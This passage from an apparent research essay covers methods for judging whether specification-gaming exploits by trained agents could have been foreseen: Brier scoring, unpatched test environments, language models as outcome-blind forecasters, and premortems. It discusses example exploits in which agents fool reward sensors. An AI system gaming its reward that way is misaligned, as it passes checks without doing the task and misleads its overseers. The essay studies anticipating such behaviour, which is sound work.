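The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they actually believe. If an exploit has a 12 percent chance of appearing, a forecaster who says 12 percent will average about 0.106 over many such cases, while one who says 30 percent will average about 0.138. Any answer other than 12 percent does worse in the long run. This discourages people from exaggerating their warnings, which they may be tempted to do because missing an exploit is usually more embarrassing than raising a false alarm, and because a judge who gives everything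 a high probability can always claim to have predicted whatever happens.

The score also penalizes a researcher who predicts gaming every time. If 10 of 50 runs produce gaming, someone who gives each run a 100 percent chance will average 0.80. Someone who gives each run a 20 percent chance, without looking at any of the environments, will average 0.16. A forecaster has to score below 0.16 to show insight into particular environments.

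### Patches, hints and vague predictions

Under this protocol, designers who hear about a likely exploit will fix it, so the exploit can't occur and a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. To avoid this, the team can fix the version it intends to use and train a separate agent on a frozen, unpatched copy. This takes extra computing time, and the copy needs to be isolated if the agent could do any harm. The unpatched copy also helps designers judge the fix. If agents never use the exploit there, the fix may not have been needed, at least for that algorithm.

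The list may also suggest ideas to the judges. A judge who would never have thought of rocking a parcel can see from the list that it might work. Collecting the unprompted answers first prevents this from affecting them, provided that judges can't change those answers after seeing the list. The list can still make an exploit seem more likely than it would have seemed to a designer working alone, so the 12 percent in the worked example probably overstates how foreseeable the exploit was.

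Vague predictions are harder to judge. "The robot will find a way to trick the sensor" would match the rocking, but also the splitting and much else. The matching rule should therefore set how specific a prediction has to be, for example by requiring both the behaviour and the reason it earns reward. The people who decide on matches shouldn't know which exploit occurred. They can compare each prediction with every item on the list, including the foils. Designers could have used a prediction that fits only one item out of ten, but one that fits nine is mostly a general suspicion.

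A general suspicion can still be worth recording if the team scores it as a prediction about a general event. A judge might give a 70 percent chance to some kind of gaming, 25 percent to some trick involving the sensor, and 12 percent to rocking. The team can calculate a separate Brier score for each prediction. If a judge gives a specific exploit a higher probability than the general event that includes it, the organisers can find this mistake before training starts.

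The full protocol takes a lot of time, and most teams won't use it for every run. A single designer could instead spend ten minutes before each run listing the exploits they expect, with a probability for each, and save the list with a date. This would take five hours for 30 runs. The lists would show how often the designer's expectations come true, and later critics could check them instead of relying on the designer's memory. They wouldn't measure hindsight bias, because there would be no comparison groups.

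### Language models as outcome-blind judges

As an exploit becomes well known, it gets harder to find people who don't know the outcome. A language model could in principle take their place, because it can't have read about anything that happened after its training data were collected. Researchers can also show the same model the environment in a hundred separate conversations, reveal the outcome in only half of them, and compare the answers, which they can't do with a person.

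The main danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model by some other route. Wen and colleagues guarded against this when they tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would work better. The models' training data ended before June 2024, at least one idea in every test pair came from a paper published after that, and the search tool could retrieve only papers from before that date.

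Some leaks are hard to prevent. A developer may continue training a model on newer material after the official cut-off date. The description of the case can also give the answer away. Wen and colleagues had a language model summarise each idea from the full paper and told it not to mention the results, but a summary by a person or model that has seen the results may still favour the winner. As one check, they tested their trained system on unpublished ideas, whose results had never been online. It was right 63.6 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent on the main test. Subject matter, rather than leakage in the main test, may explain most of this drop. Researchers in language processing ran the experiments on the unpublished ideas, some of which came from an AI system, so the ideas were probably about that field. The trained system had scored about the same (64.4 percent) on the published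 pairs from language processing that the human experts judged.

Kirgis and colleagues also used unpublished papers so that the answers wouldn't be on the web or in the agents' training data. For specification gaming, the equivalent is a new environment whose results the team hasn't released. A simple test for leakage is to give the model only the environment's name and ask what the agent did there. If its answers are better than guesses, the result has probably leaked.

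A model that doesn't know the outcome can still be a poor forecaster. Without special training, the leading models that Wen and colleagues tested did no better than guessing, even with the search tool. If a model like that gives an exploit a 12 percent chance, its forecast is little evidence of what a competent designer would have thought. Before relying on a model's forecasts, researchers need to show that they are accurate on other runs.

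A very good model creates the opposite problem, because it may have read far more about specification gaming than any designer could and predict exploits that no competent person would have expected. Its forecast would show that the available evidence pointed to the exploit, but would be a poor basis for blaming anyone. Current models also can't be used to judge whether OpenAI could have predicted the boat race exploit in 2016, because they have all read about it. Telling them to forget it is much like telling people to ignore an outcome they already know, which doesn't work.

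### Imagining failure in advance

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which the members of a team imagine that their project has already failed and write down why. For a training run, they would suppose that the agent has earned a very high score without doing the task, and then explain how. This makes use of hindsight, since people seem to find it easier to explain an event that has happened than to predict one that might.

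There is little evidence that premortems improve predictions. In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations of an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible, but longer explanations aren't necessarily more accurate. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later found that a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did, which is an improvement only if they were overconfident to begin with.

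Research on hindsight bias suggests that a premortem might mislead, because explaining something can make people believe it. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues (1980) in which people explained data suggesting that risk-taking made firefighters better, or worse, at their jobs. They went on believing the conclusion even after learning that the data were fake. A team that has written a vivid account of how its robot will game its specification may likewise overestimate the probability of that exploit.

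The exercise could also make a team complacent. Students who struggled to think of ten ways for the Gurka war to end differently became more confident in the ending they knew. Designers who try to think of ten exploits and get stuck after four may conclude that their environment is nearly safe, when they have only run out of ideas. As with the readers of exploit stories, it might help to remind them that they may be stuck because they know little about what the algorithm will find.

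A premortem takes little effort, and any exploit it reveals is worth checking, however it affects the team's probabilities. It should come after the judges have sealed their unprompted answers, because otherwise nobody could tell what they would have expected without it. A team with enough judges could also test the technique by giving a premortem to a randomly chosen half of them before the unprompted stage. If that half names more of the exploits that occur, without a matching increase in false alarms, the premortem has improved their foresight rather than just made them more suspicious.
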